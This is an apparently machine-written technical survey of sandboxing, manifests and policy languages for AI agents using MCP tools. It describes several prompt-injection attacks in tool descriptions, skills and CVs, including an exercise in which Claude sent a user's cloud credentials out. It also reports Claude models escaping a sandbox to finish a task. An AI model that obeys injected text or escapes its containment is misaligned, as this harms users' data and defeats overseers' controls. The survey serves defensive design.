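# Sandboxing and access-control policies for AI agents that use outside tools, files and networks

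## Why AI agents need controlled access to the outside world

Operating systems have used sandboxing and access control for decades to limit what programs can do, and engineers now apply both to AI agents. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. An access-control policy is a set of rules that allows some actions, denies others and sends the rest to someone for approval. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until a task is done. Its actions may read files, run commands, call online services or send messages. Each action needs access to some resource, which can be a file, a network host, a credential such as a password, a device or an account.

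An AI agent is of little use without access to outside tools, files and networks, but that access also lets it do damage. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm one failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible harm has grown because people keep giving agents more access. Anthropic's developers, for example, now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have ruled out a year earlier. Access control limits the harm a failure can do, however likely the failure is.

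### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model returns a final message. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the text file that introduces a code repository. The model returns a tool call that prints the existing README, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt.

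In this arrangement, the model only outputs text, and ordinary software carries out the actions it requests. Other software between them can therefore block a request. A reference monitor is a component placed there to check every protected action against the policy, and the agent can neither bypass nor alter it.

The loop also has a weakness because everything the agent reads joins the same prompt as its instructions. Each old prompt in Codex is an exact prefix of the new one, so a file that the agent opened at the first step is normally still there many steps later. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label doesn't prevent the model from acting on instructions in a low-weight item. Since one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, few users will follow every step.

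### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how hosts, clients and servers divide the work. The host is the application the user runs, such as a code editor or a chat program. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. A server is a program that provides a service, such as reading local files or querying a database, and may run on the user's machine or somewhere on the internet.

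A tool call passes through these parts in a fixed order. The client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs. The host merges the lists from all servers and presents them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and, according to the Model Context Protocol overview, adds the result to the conversation. The July 2026 version of the protocol dropped the opening handshake between client and server. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* shows that every request now carries its own protocol version and client details along with the tool's name and arguments.

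The Model Context Protocol specification makes the host responsible for permissions, consent and policy enforcement. It also isolates servers, so that a server sees neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. This isolation applies only to messages and doesn't limit what a server can do to the machine it runs on. A local server is a downloaded program, and the protocol's *Security Best Practices* has clients warn users that it runs with the same privileges as the client. On an ordinary laptop, that usually means all the privileges of the person logged in. A weather server could read that person's private keys while its protocol messages looked normal. The guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command and obtain consent, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

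At least two major products leave local servers outside their sandboxes. The Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin says that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Anthropic first ran local servers inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that contains its Cowork agent, then moved them out. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were harder to audit and broke when the machine updated, and some could not work because they needed local databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install.

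Remote servers cannot read the user's disk, but their operators can change what a tool does after the user has approved it. Many of these servers also offer tools without authentication. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement that found this in about 41 per cent of 7,973 reachable remote MCP servers.

### An agent that documents a repository

Suppose a developer asks an agent to document a code repository on her laptop. The agent reads the repository's files, fetches the manual for one of the code's libraries from a single website, and writes a README. If the model runs remotely, the program around it also needs a connection to the model's provider. The job requires no other access, but the agent can reach much more if it inherits the developer's privileges.

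| Kind of access | What the task needs | What the developer's full privileges add |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The repository's folder | Private keys, cloud credentials, every other project |
| Writing files | The README | Source code, build scripts, settings that take effect at the next login |
| Network | Fetching pages from one website | Sending any file to any host |
| Running programs | Little or nothing | Any command the developer could type |

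The agent could leak the source code, slip a change into a build script or delete the repository. Narrow permissions would prevent most of this. But an agent with only the permissions in the middle column can still copy a password from a configuration file into a README that the developer then publishes. It can also write installation instructions that lead readers to a malicious package. Even requesting a web page reveals some information, because the website's owner sees which address the agent requested.

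### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious. For example, a developer might tell an agent to bypass a check that annoys her, or approve a destructive command she does not understand.

Misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Weaker models tend to misread situations and make obvious errors. Stronger models make fewer of these errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A documentation agent that cannot find a fact in the repository might search the developer's other folders without anyone intending harm.

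Outside attack covers ordinary intrusions into the software around the model as well as prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model's context steers it to act against what its user or operator wants. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. For the documentation agent, the hidden sentence could be in a code comment or on a reference page. Using a trustworthy connector doesn't prevent this, since, as Anthropic points out, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README containing injected instructions into the model's context.

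The article's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless programs once let attackers run commands by typing them into a form field. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Developers can train models to favour real instructions, mark outside content as data, or scan for attacks. David C thinks these measures only make a successful attack less likely, and thinks it quite possible that no full remedy will ever exist.

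Such attacks now succeed much less often. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model. The success rate rose to 5 to 6 per cent when an attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to the model's responses. That level of resistance is hard to accept as the only protection for an agent that reads public pages all day.

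The three origins can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that resembled routine setup instructions. The prompt included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user submitted the attacker's prompt, a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment can stop such an attack, by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the transfer at the network no matter who requested it.

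### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists were working on how to stop programs from leaking data long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Systems of the time could already stop the service from accessing data without permission, but they could not easily stop it from passing on data it had legitimately received. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He noted that a service that does poor work leaves evidence in its output, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with AI agents today, since a call that sends data out because of a poisoned tool result is still logged as successful and authorised.

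Lampson grouped the possible leaks into three classes. The service may write to storage that another program can read. It may encode information in a legitimate channel, such as the bill it sends. Or it may use a covert channel, one not intended for communication, for instance by varying the machine's load in a pattern that another program can observe. In the documentation example, the README and the page requests are legitimate channels, and they have to stay open for the task to get done.

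To keep a program confined, any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. A sandboxed agent that can call an unsandboxed local MCP server is therefore not confined, unless the server deserves full trust. Banning a program from calling any others would also confine it, but Lampson called this quite impractical.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. The best known is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. This limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to check when something goes wrong.

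The principle of fail-safe defaults, now usually called default deny, is that a policy refuses whatever it does not expressly permit. Such a policy uses an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations or actions. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice because they tend to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. An allowlist can also be much shorter. The documentation agent's would contain one folder, one website and one output file, while a list of forbidden places would have to name every folder that might contain a secret.

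Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Economy of mechanism keeps the checking code small enough for people to inspect line by line. Open design means that protection must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Separation of privilege requires two keys where one might be compromised. Least common mechanism reduces the mechanisms that users share, since anything shared can carry information between them. Psychological acceptability means that controls are easy enough for people to apply correctly and routinely. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight principles as a warning of trouble, and did not consider the principles absolute rules.

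The third classic, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

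Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. It had authority from both the operators and the user, but no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority gets it to use its own on their behalf. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. Users could then give the compiler only tickets that they already held.

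### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

The documentation agent is a deputy of the same kind. It holds the developer's authority over her files, and whoever writes a web page it reads can influence how it uses that authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because their version of the flaw, unlike the classical one, may have no fix. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each, but nobody can reliably trace a model's tool call to the sentence that prompted it.

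One response is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied literally, this rule would stop the documentation task at the first fetched page, because the page's author has no right to write to the repository. A usable version has to leave the agent some authority after it reads a stranger's text, and it is hard to decide how much.

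Wei and Xiong argue that for sixty years access control was designed on the assumption that code the user trusts fixes the set of requests, and that agents break this assumption by writing their own requests. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly contrast conventional software, which fixes its sequence of calls in code and keeps that logic separate from untrusted data, with an agent, which composes the sequence at run time from text that mixes the two. Wei and Xiong's historical claim is somewhat too broad, since Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, including hostile ones. But the cautious customer Lampson described gave the service only the data it needed as input, and the service's code did not change during the run. A user typically gives an agent broad authority to act in her name, and strangers can redirect the agent partway through the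 job.

This makes least privilege hard to apply, because the access a task needs depends on a plan that does not yet exist. The documentation agent could summarise the code itself or send it to an online summarising service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly would still be excessive, because the first plan does the same job without disclosing anything to the service. Complete mediation is also harder, because checking whether an agent may call a mail tool does not control what it sends or to whom. Wei and Xiong therefore want policies to govern an action's effects, meaning the data it reads, the data it discloses and to whom, the state it changes and the money it spends. Their paper specifies such a system but does not measure one in operation. They also accept that authorisation cannot make an agent competent or benign, so a policy that keeps the developer's keys on her laptop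 could still allow the agent to write a README full of errors.

Zhou and Zhang define a grant as the part of a user's authority that she delegates to an agent for one task, under stated conditions. They distinguish it from the availability of a tool and from information the agent picks up during the task. The documentation agent may learn from a reference page how a function works, but nothing on that page can authorize it to send the source code anywhere. To maintain this distinction, the developer, or software acting for her, has to set the limits before the agent reads its first page. A manifest, which is a machine-readable file, can list the kinds of access a tool requests.

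## Manifests that declare what a tool may reach

A manifest restricts a tool only when other software reads it and blocks whatever it doesn't list. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) provides a manifest format for MCP servers, AgentManifest, and a program that enforces it, AgentBox. The paper's running example is a documentation agent much like the developer's. It uses a FileSystem server to read the repository and write the README, and a Fetch server to retrieve pages of the manual.

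Neither server ordinarily has limits of its own. A client may prompt the user to approve a tool before it runs, but according to *My Credentials, Please* (2026), that prompt does not restrict which paths the server's process can open. A developer who lets the FileSystem server read one source file has not stopped it from reading her private keys.

### A vocabulary of eighteen capabilities

AgentBound starts from a fixed list of capabilities because software can only enforce requests that developers phrase in the same way. To compile the list, Bühler and colleagues found 23 studies of AI agents and excluded 12 that dealt with matters such as social impact. From the other 11, they identified 16 uses, including medical reporting, tutoring and robotics. They broke each use into technical actions and matched each action with the closest Android permission, such as INTERNET for looking something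 up online.

Most MCP servers run on desktop computers, so the team then compared the result with the consent controls in macOS, which ask the user before an application can use resources such as the camera. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one capability. They also added access that desktop programs need regardless of their purpose, such as reading environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a program. These variables often include keys for online services.

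| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read clipboard, write clipboard |

The capability to read files covers every file on the machine, and the capability to make outgoing connections covers every host on the internet. Both are narrowed later, when somebody runs the server.

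### From a capability to one folder and one website

An AgentManifest is a JSON file, JSON being a plain-text format for structured data. It contains a short description in English, for human reviewers, and a list of capabilities. With simplified field names, the manifest for the FileSystem server looks like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads and writes files on the local machine.",
  "capabilities": [
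    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The Fetch server needs only one capability:

```json
{
  "description": "Fetches content from websites.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

A server's creator writes its manifest once for all users, so neither manifest can name the developer's repository or the documentation site. The agent must supply those details when it first runs, binding each file capability to a directory and an access mode (read-only or read-write), and the network capability to a web address. A dialog then prompts the developer to approve reading the repository, writing the README and connecting to the documentation site. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, such as an environment variable, AgentBox aborts the run.

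The manifest therefore sets an upper limit on access, and the user approves narrower access within it. The manifest can include the address of a fixed target, such as the only weather service a server contacts, so the user doesn't have to decide on it. Targets that vary, such as the project folder, need fresh consent on every run, and people who see many consent dialogs tend to stop reading them.

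AgentBox enforces the approved permissions by starting each server in its own Docker container, which isolates a process from the rest of the machine. The container begins with no privileges. AgentBox then mounts the approved folders, which makes them the only user files visible inside the container. It passes in only the approved environment variables and sets firewall rules for the approved hosts. The servers need no changes. So far, AgentBox offers this level of control only for files, environment variables and network connections. It can only allow or block a camera or microphone entirely, and Bühler and colleagues suggest that finer control would require a trusted companion application.

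In one attack they trace through the documentation example, the attacker alters a tool's description to instruct the model to blank every file after reading it and send the contents to the attacker's website. The model may attempt both actions, but the first fails because the source folder is read-only, and the second because the firewall has no rule for the attacker's site.

Even with the servers in separate containers, text from the repository can reach the approved website, because the agent receives the FileSystem server's output and can include it in a request to the Fetch server.

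The network limit is also looser than a user would expect from the dialog. The user approves a web address, but the firewall filters by IP address. AgentBox looks up each host name's IP addresses only once, when the container starts, and adds them to the firewall. If the site later moves to a new IP address, the connection fails until someone restarts the server. Many unrelated websites share IP addresses through the same hosting company, so a rule that admits one of them can admit the others. The rule also can't distinguish between pages on the same site. A proxy that reads the host name in every request avoids most of these problems.

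A smaller gap is that AgentBox installs the server's package from a public registry before it closes the network, so any script that runs during installation has an open connection.

### What 296 servers ask for

To find out what real servers need, Bühler and colleagues selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and downloaded 296 of them. For each server, GPT-5-mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, giving a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merged the drafts into one, while ordinary software rejected any capability outside the vocabulary. The team did this once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's full list of permissions. The two runs cost $99.25 in total.

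Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1 per cent of the manifests, reading environment variables in 79.6 per cent, reading files in 74.1 per cent and writing files in 49.3 per cent. Other permissions were rare. At least 57 per cent of the servers therefore request both file reading and internet access, which is all a program needs to steal a document. Because a harmless server and a malicious one will often request the same permissions, most of the protection has to come from restricting which folders and websites each server can reach.

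The Android vocabulary mainly added errors. It produced requests for access to text messages and precise location for servers that actually control a plugged-in phone by running commands, and AgentBound's own list already covers running commands.

These percentages come from manifests that a model inferred from code, so they are only as accurate as those manifests. To check them, two of the researchers each wrote manifests by hand for 24 of 48 servers, which took about twenty minutes per server. They then compared the two sets, treating each capability of each server as a separate yes-or-no decision. The comparison used 17 capabilities, one fewer than the published list, and the generator agreed with the human on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.5 per cent.

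That figure makes the generator look more accurate than it is, because a typical server needs only a few capabilities and most of the 816 answers are obviously no. The generator's whole manifest matched the human's for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58 per cent. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator left out a capability that the human had listed. This is the safer kind of mistake, because under default deny the server would break and somebody would notice. The other six would have given a server access it did not need.

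For the second check, Bühler and colleagues opened public issues on 96 server projects, asking the maintainers whether the generated manifest was correct and complete. Seventeen accepted it, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 never answered. The paper's abstract reports 80.9 per cent accuracy, which is 17 of the 21 who accepted or rejected the manifest. Even if those 21 were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 92 per cent, and maintainers who answer an unsolicited issue are probably not typical. The paper also reports that the manifests missed nothing, but its only evidence is that no maintainer mentioned a gap.

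The critical replies were more useful than the score. One maintainer wanted the manifest to name the exact environment variables the server reads. Another pointed out that his server only called online services and did not need to read files. Some suggested marking capabilities as required or optional, so cautious users could refuse the optional ones.

### Attacks that stay within their permissions

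For the first security test, the team wrote a server to steal an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. When run directly on the computer, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not see the key file.

The team then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and AgentBox blocked eight. Two of the eight, a maps server and a weather server, tried to switch at run time from their usual online service to a different host. The other six needed files, commands or hosts that nobody had approved. Another server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped only those that touched system resources.

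Five got through because they never exceeded their permissions. One was a server for telling the time, whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different, legitimate server. The money would have gone to the wrong account through a permitted call with a changed argument, without any process opening a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden host. Another server was vulnerable to SQL injection, but AgentBox had to allow its database connection because the server needed it to work.

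The test conditions favoured AgentBox in that the researchers wrote or checked the manifests. For the four servers in the first collection, they used manifests generated from the benign originals. A tester then gave consent at run time. The results indicate what the container can do with an accurate manifest and a sensible user. An attacker who publishes a server would also write its manifest, and could request the access the attack needs.

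This kind of protection adds little delay. In tests of five servers on a Mac and a Linux machine, starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer in the container, excluding the time to download and install its package. After that, reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, far less time than the model takes to produce a single response.

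### Why developers ask for too much

Android has had manifests since its first release, and early studies show how developers fill them in. Each app had to list its permissions, and users had to accept the whole list to install the app. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with those that their code could use. About a third of the apps requested too many. More than half of these had just one unnecessary permission, and only 6 per cent had more than four.

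The main cause was poor documentation. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for 78 functions, but Felt and colleagues tested the system and found 1,259 functions that required one. Developers had to guess or consult message boards, and some added permissions hoping to make an app work. Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege.

In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular Android apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. As the apps aged, developers added permissions far more often than they removed them, and 44.8 per cent of the apps had more than they needed. Android's list of permissions grew from 103 in April 2009 to 165 in December 2011, but the additions mostly served phone makers and new hardware. They rarely split an old permission into narrower ones,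 so a radio app that needed only one server still had to request access to the whole internet.

AgentBound avoids that last problem by binding each capability to a target. Developers of MCP tools can still request more permissions than a tool needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, includes examples such as an email summariser that can also delete and send mail. Servers also accumulate permissions as features are added and keep them after the features are removed. An attacker who steers an agent with several such tools gains the combined access of them all.

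The permissions a tool needs depend on the task, so better documentation would not remove every excess permission. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that analyses code repositories and may also collect local settings files and send its report to an outside service. Those actions could be legitimate for some requests but excessive for others. A manifest that comes with a tool has to cover every task the tool might serve, so it is too broad for most of them.

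### Why authors of skills declare too little

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a procedure. The instructions go into the model's context, and the agent carries them out with its existing privileges. The usual skill format has an optional field for listing tools, which resembles a manifest, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that listing a tool there only approves it in advance. In at least one major agent, this removes the confirmation prompt for that tool and leaves all the others available.

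Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half contained evidence that they could run commands, 31 per cent that they could send data over the network and 13 per cent that they could reach credentials. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared anything, and 59 per cent of those declared less than their files could do. The researchers used language models to infer these abilities from the files, so the figures describe what a skill could do, not what it does in use.

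Android developers made the opposite mistake of requesting too many permissions, and Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks an app from using a permission it did not request, so developers who are unsure request more. The field in a skill blocks nothing, so an author loses nothing by leaving it empty. Authors filled in the field about twice as often on ClawHub as on skillsmp, the other marketplace, but 88 per cent of ClawHub's declarations were incomplete, against 31 per cent of skillsmp's.

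Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose a skill manifest that restricts the agent. Each entry names a capability and specifies whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user to confirm it. An entry can also carry constraints, such as limiting file access to the current project or banning certain command patterns. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a capability and checks for an entry that permits it. If the user confirms an action for the rest of the session, the original constraints still apply, so the approval cannot extend to other folders.

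Commands need additional checks because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard has a second, read-only agent inspect the command and any scripts it runs and list the capabilities they require. SkillGuard then checks that list against the manifest, and it blocks the command if the inspection fails. This lets it detect a script that quietly uploads a document, but also makes a language model's judgement part of the trusted computing base, the components whose failure would break the protection.

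Pan and colleagues first tested whether their vocabulary was wide enough. Two of them read 1,260 skills and marked every explicit instruction to act on a resource, such as a file or a web page. They found such instructions in 784 of the skills, and the vocabulary covered 1,407 of the 1,408 resources involved.

They then tested 50 skills into which an attacker had inserted a malicious instruction, either disguised as a plausible step or stated bluntly. The first two columns of figures show how often the attack succeeded without and with SkillGuard, and the last shows how often the agent completed its legitimate task despite a disguised instruction.

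| Agent and model | Disguised attack | Blunt attack | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but many still succeeded. Codex gained the most protection and was also the only agent that completed less useful work. Pan and colleagues call that loss slight, but Codex completed 32 tasks instead of 40. They suggest that the manifests sometimes lacked a capability that the legitimate work required. Claude Code's attack rates were low partly because it often failed to finish complicated jobs, including harmful ones.

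The agents also used 24.7 per cent more tokens on average. Claude Code finished 43 per cent sooner because it tended to stop after a refusal, while Codex took 92 per cent longer because it kept making new plans.

Some of the remaining attacks needed no extra permissions. In one, a skill for handling email included an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same capabilities as sending, which the manifest had to allow. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it had permission to edit. Limiting the manifest to particular web domains would help against some attacks like the first, but no list of capabilities can prevent the second.

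The tests approved every confirmation automatically, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills, which represents an attacker who can tamper with a skill but not its manifest.

### Tools that change after approval

A developer can change a tool after a user has approved it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often this happens in the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6 per cent, the change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these may be harmless rewrites of a description. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 per cent)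 moved their remote service to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not notify clients that have already installed them.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's security scanner, although only 56 per cent of the scanner's findings in a sample he checked by hand were correct. The registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools, so a user cannot look up whether a tool has changed since she approved it.

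One remedy is for the tool's provider to sign each definition. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose an MCP extension in which the signed definition contains the tool's name, description, expected inputs, version and required permissions. The client verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and then stores the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The client asks for approval again if a later definition has a new version number or a different hash, and it reports tampering if the hash has changed but the version number hasn't. The definition can also include a hash of the contract for the service behind the tool, which formally describes the requests the service accepts.

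A signature shows who published a definition, but not what the tool's code does. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that gains approval and later begins to search the user's documents for financial information, though it is still labeled version 1.0. Their system would catch this if the provider had to change the definition or the contract. But a provider who changed only the code on the server could leave both as they were and pass every check. Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how well it works.

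Wei and Xiong argue that a client should re-examine what a tool does whenever its version changes, but behaviour can also change without a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that sent the same recorded requests to tools on 16 servers at intervals and compared the responses. From 22 days onward, seven tools consistently gave different responses, although every server still reported its original version. Some of this variation is harmless, since one of the tools returns a reading of current conditions. In a simulated attack in which tools changed after approval, checking responses this way reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. The method can detect only changes that its sample requests reveal, and in a separate test on changes made through the registry, it caught three out of seven.

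An expiry date in a manifest would force a new decision even when nobody has noticed a change. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest with an expiry date, a version, a list of permitted operations, limits on their scope and the publisher's signature. The paper presents this sketch as an illustration and warns against deploying it as it stands.

If a local server turns malicious, a container limits it to the access it already had. In the AgentBound tests, the servers that AgentBox blocked included the one that changed its behaviour after approval. A container does not help with remote servers, because their code runs on somebody else's machine.

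### A manifest that lists checkpoints

The manifest in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* declares when software must check the agent and which policy applies at each check, rather than what a tool may reach. Checks occur at eight moments: the start and end of a session, the arrival of input, the release of the final output, and the points before and after each model call and each tool call. At each one, the program running the agent submits a snapshot of the current state and receives a verdict to allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to an approver or replace the content, for example with a redacted version. If the check itself fails, the verdict is to deny.

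In Microsoft's example, an agent must not send email outside its organisation. The manifest attaches a policy that runs before a tool call, checks the recipient's address and blocks the call if the address is external. AgentBound cannot express this rule because it can only allow or block the connection to the mail service. Such a policy could also have stopped the inbox from being forwarded in the SkillGuard tests, if the destination was outside the organisation.

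The weak point is the program running the agent, which must request every check and obey every verdict. The specification's software keeps no memory between checks, so a rule about earlier actions works only if that program records them and includes them in the snapshot. Checks on tool calls also cannot show what a local server does while it answers, so limiting that server's access to files still takes something like AgentBox's container. An organisation could reasonably use both the specification and a container, although Microsoft still labels the specification a public preview and warns that details of the manifest may change.

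The manifest only points to the policy, which someone still has to write. A ban on external recipients would suit an agent that circulates internal reports, but would stop an agent that answers customers from doing its job.

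## How access rules are written and derived from a task

A manifest has to cover every task a tool might serve, so each task needs narrower rules of its own. A rule names who is acting, the action, the arguments it may take and any condition that must hold, and it ends in a verdict to allow, deny or ask. Three rules would cover the developer's documentation agent:

| Who | Action | Arguments | Condition | Verdict |
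|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation agent | Read a file | Any path in the repository's folder | None | Allow |
| Documentation agent | Fetch a page | Any page on the library's documentation site | The request does not draw on a file that holds secrets | Allow |
| Documentation agent | Write a file | The repository's README | None | Ask the developer |

Default deny blocks everything else, such as running a command. The agent may have to read a settings file to document it, so the first rule allows that. The second rule then blocks page requests that could send out the file's passwords.

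### Rego, Cedar and Datalog

Policy languages express such rules in a form that software can evaluate exactly. Rego belongs to Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that receives a description of a request and returns a decision. The first rule looks like this in Rego:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "documentation"
    input.action == "read_file"
    startswith(input.path, "/repo/")
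}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold for the rule to allow the request. The top line makes denial the default. Without it, a request that matches no rule returns "undefined", and some programs then let the request through, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) warn in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. Rego compares the path as plain text, so the program that submits the request must first determine which file the path actually leads to. A Rego policy can return any value, including "ask".

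Cedar, an open language from Amazon, has a stricter form. The second rule becomes:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"documentation",
  action == Action::"fetch_page",
  resource == Site::"docs.example.org"
)
unless { context.carries_secret };
```

Cedar denies requests by default, and one matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. It returns only allow or deny, so the program that runs the agent has to handle approvals. Because Cedar has no loops, analysis tools can prove properties of a whole set of policies, for example that a revised version allows nothing the old one denied.

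The Cedar rule depends on other software to report whether the request carries a secret. Datalog, a language for querying databases, can work that out from a record of earlier events. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use it for agents in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their style, the condition takes three lines, in which ":-" means "if":

```
secret(E) :- reads_secret_file(E).
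secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)   :- fetches_page(A), secret(A).
```

The second line refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length, such as a page request that depends on a summary that depends on the settings file. Rego and Cedar don't allow a rule to refer to itself. Even with such rules, Datalog evaluation always finishes with a single answer when the set of facts is finite, which matters because the agent has to wait for the decision. The software enforces the policy as written, so Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants and that the recorded facts are accurate.

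### Rules that people write in advance

*AGENTCAP* (2026) tests an authorisation system with handwritten policies. Its developers wrote each policy from the tools' input formats and descriptions of the users' tasks, then froze it before testing. The rules specify which data fields are untrusted and which arguments are sensitive. Some require the agent to gather certain information before it changes anything, and others prevent it from holding two permissions that are dangerous together. No rule depends on the wording of a particular attack, so rephrasing an attack doesn't get around them.

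Writing such rules takes expertise, and a fixed policy has to suit requests that its author never saw. A model can help draft them. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a model drafts the reference policies, which then go through several rounds of revision with a person checking them. This process is practical for a benchmark or a company's standard procedures, but few users would do it for every request.

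### Rules from the request and trusted context

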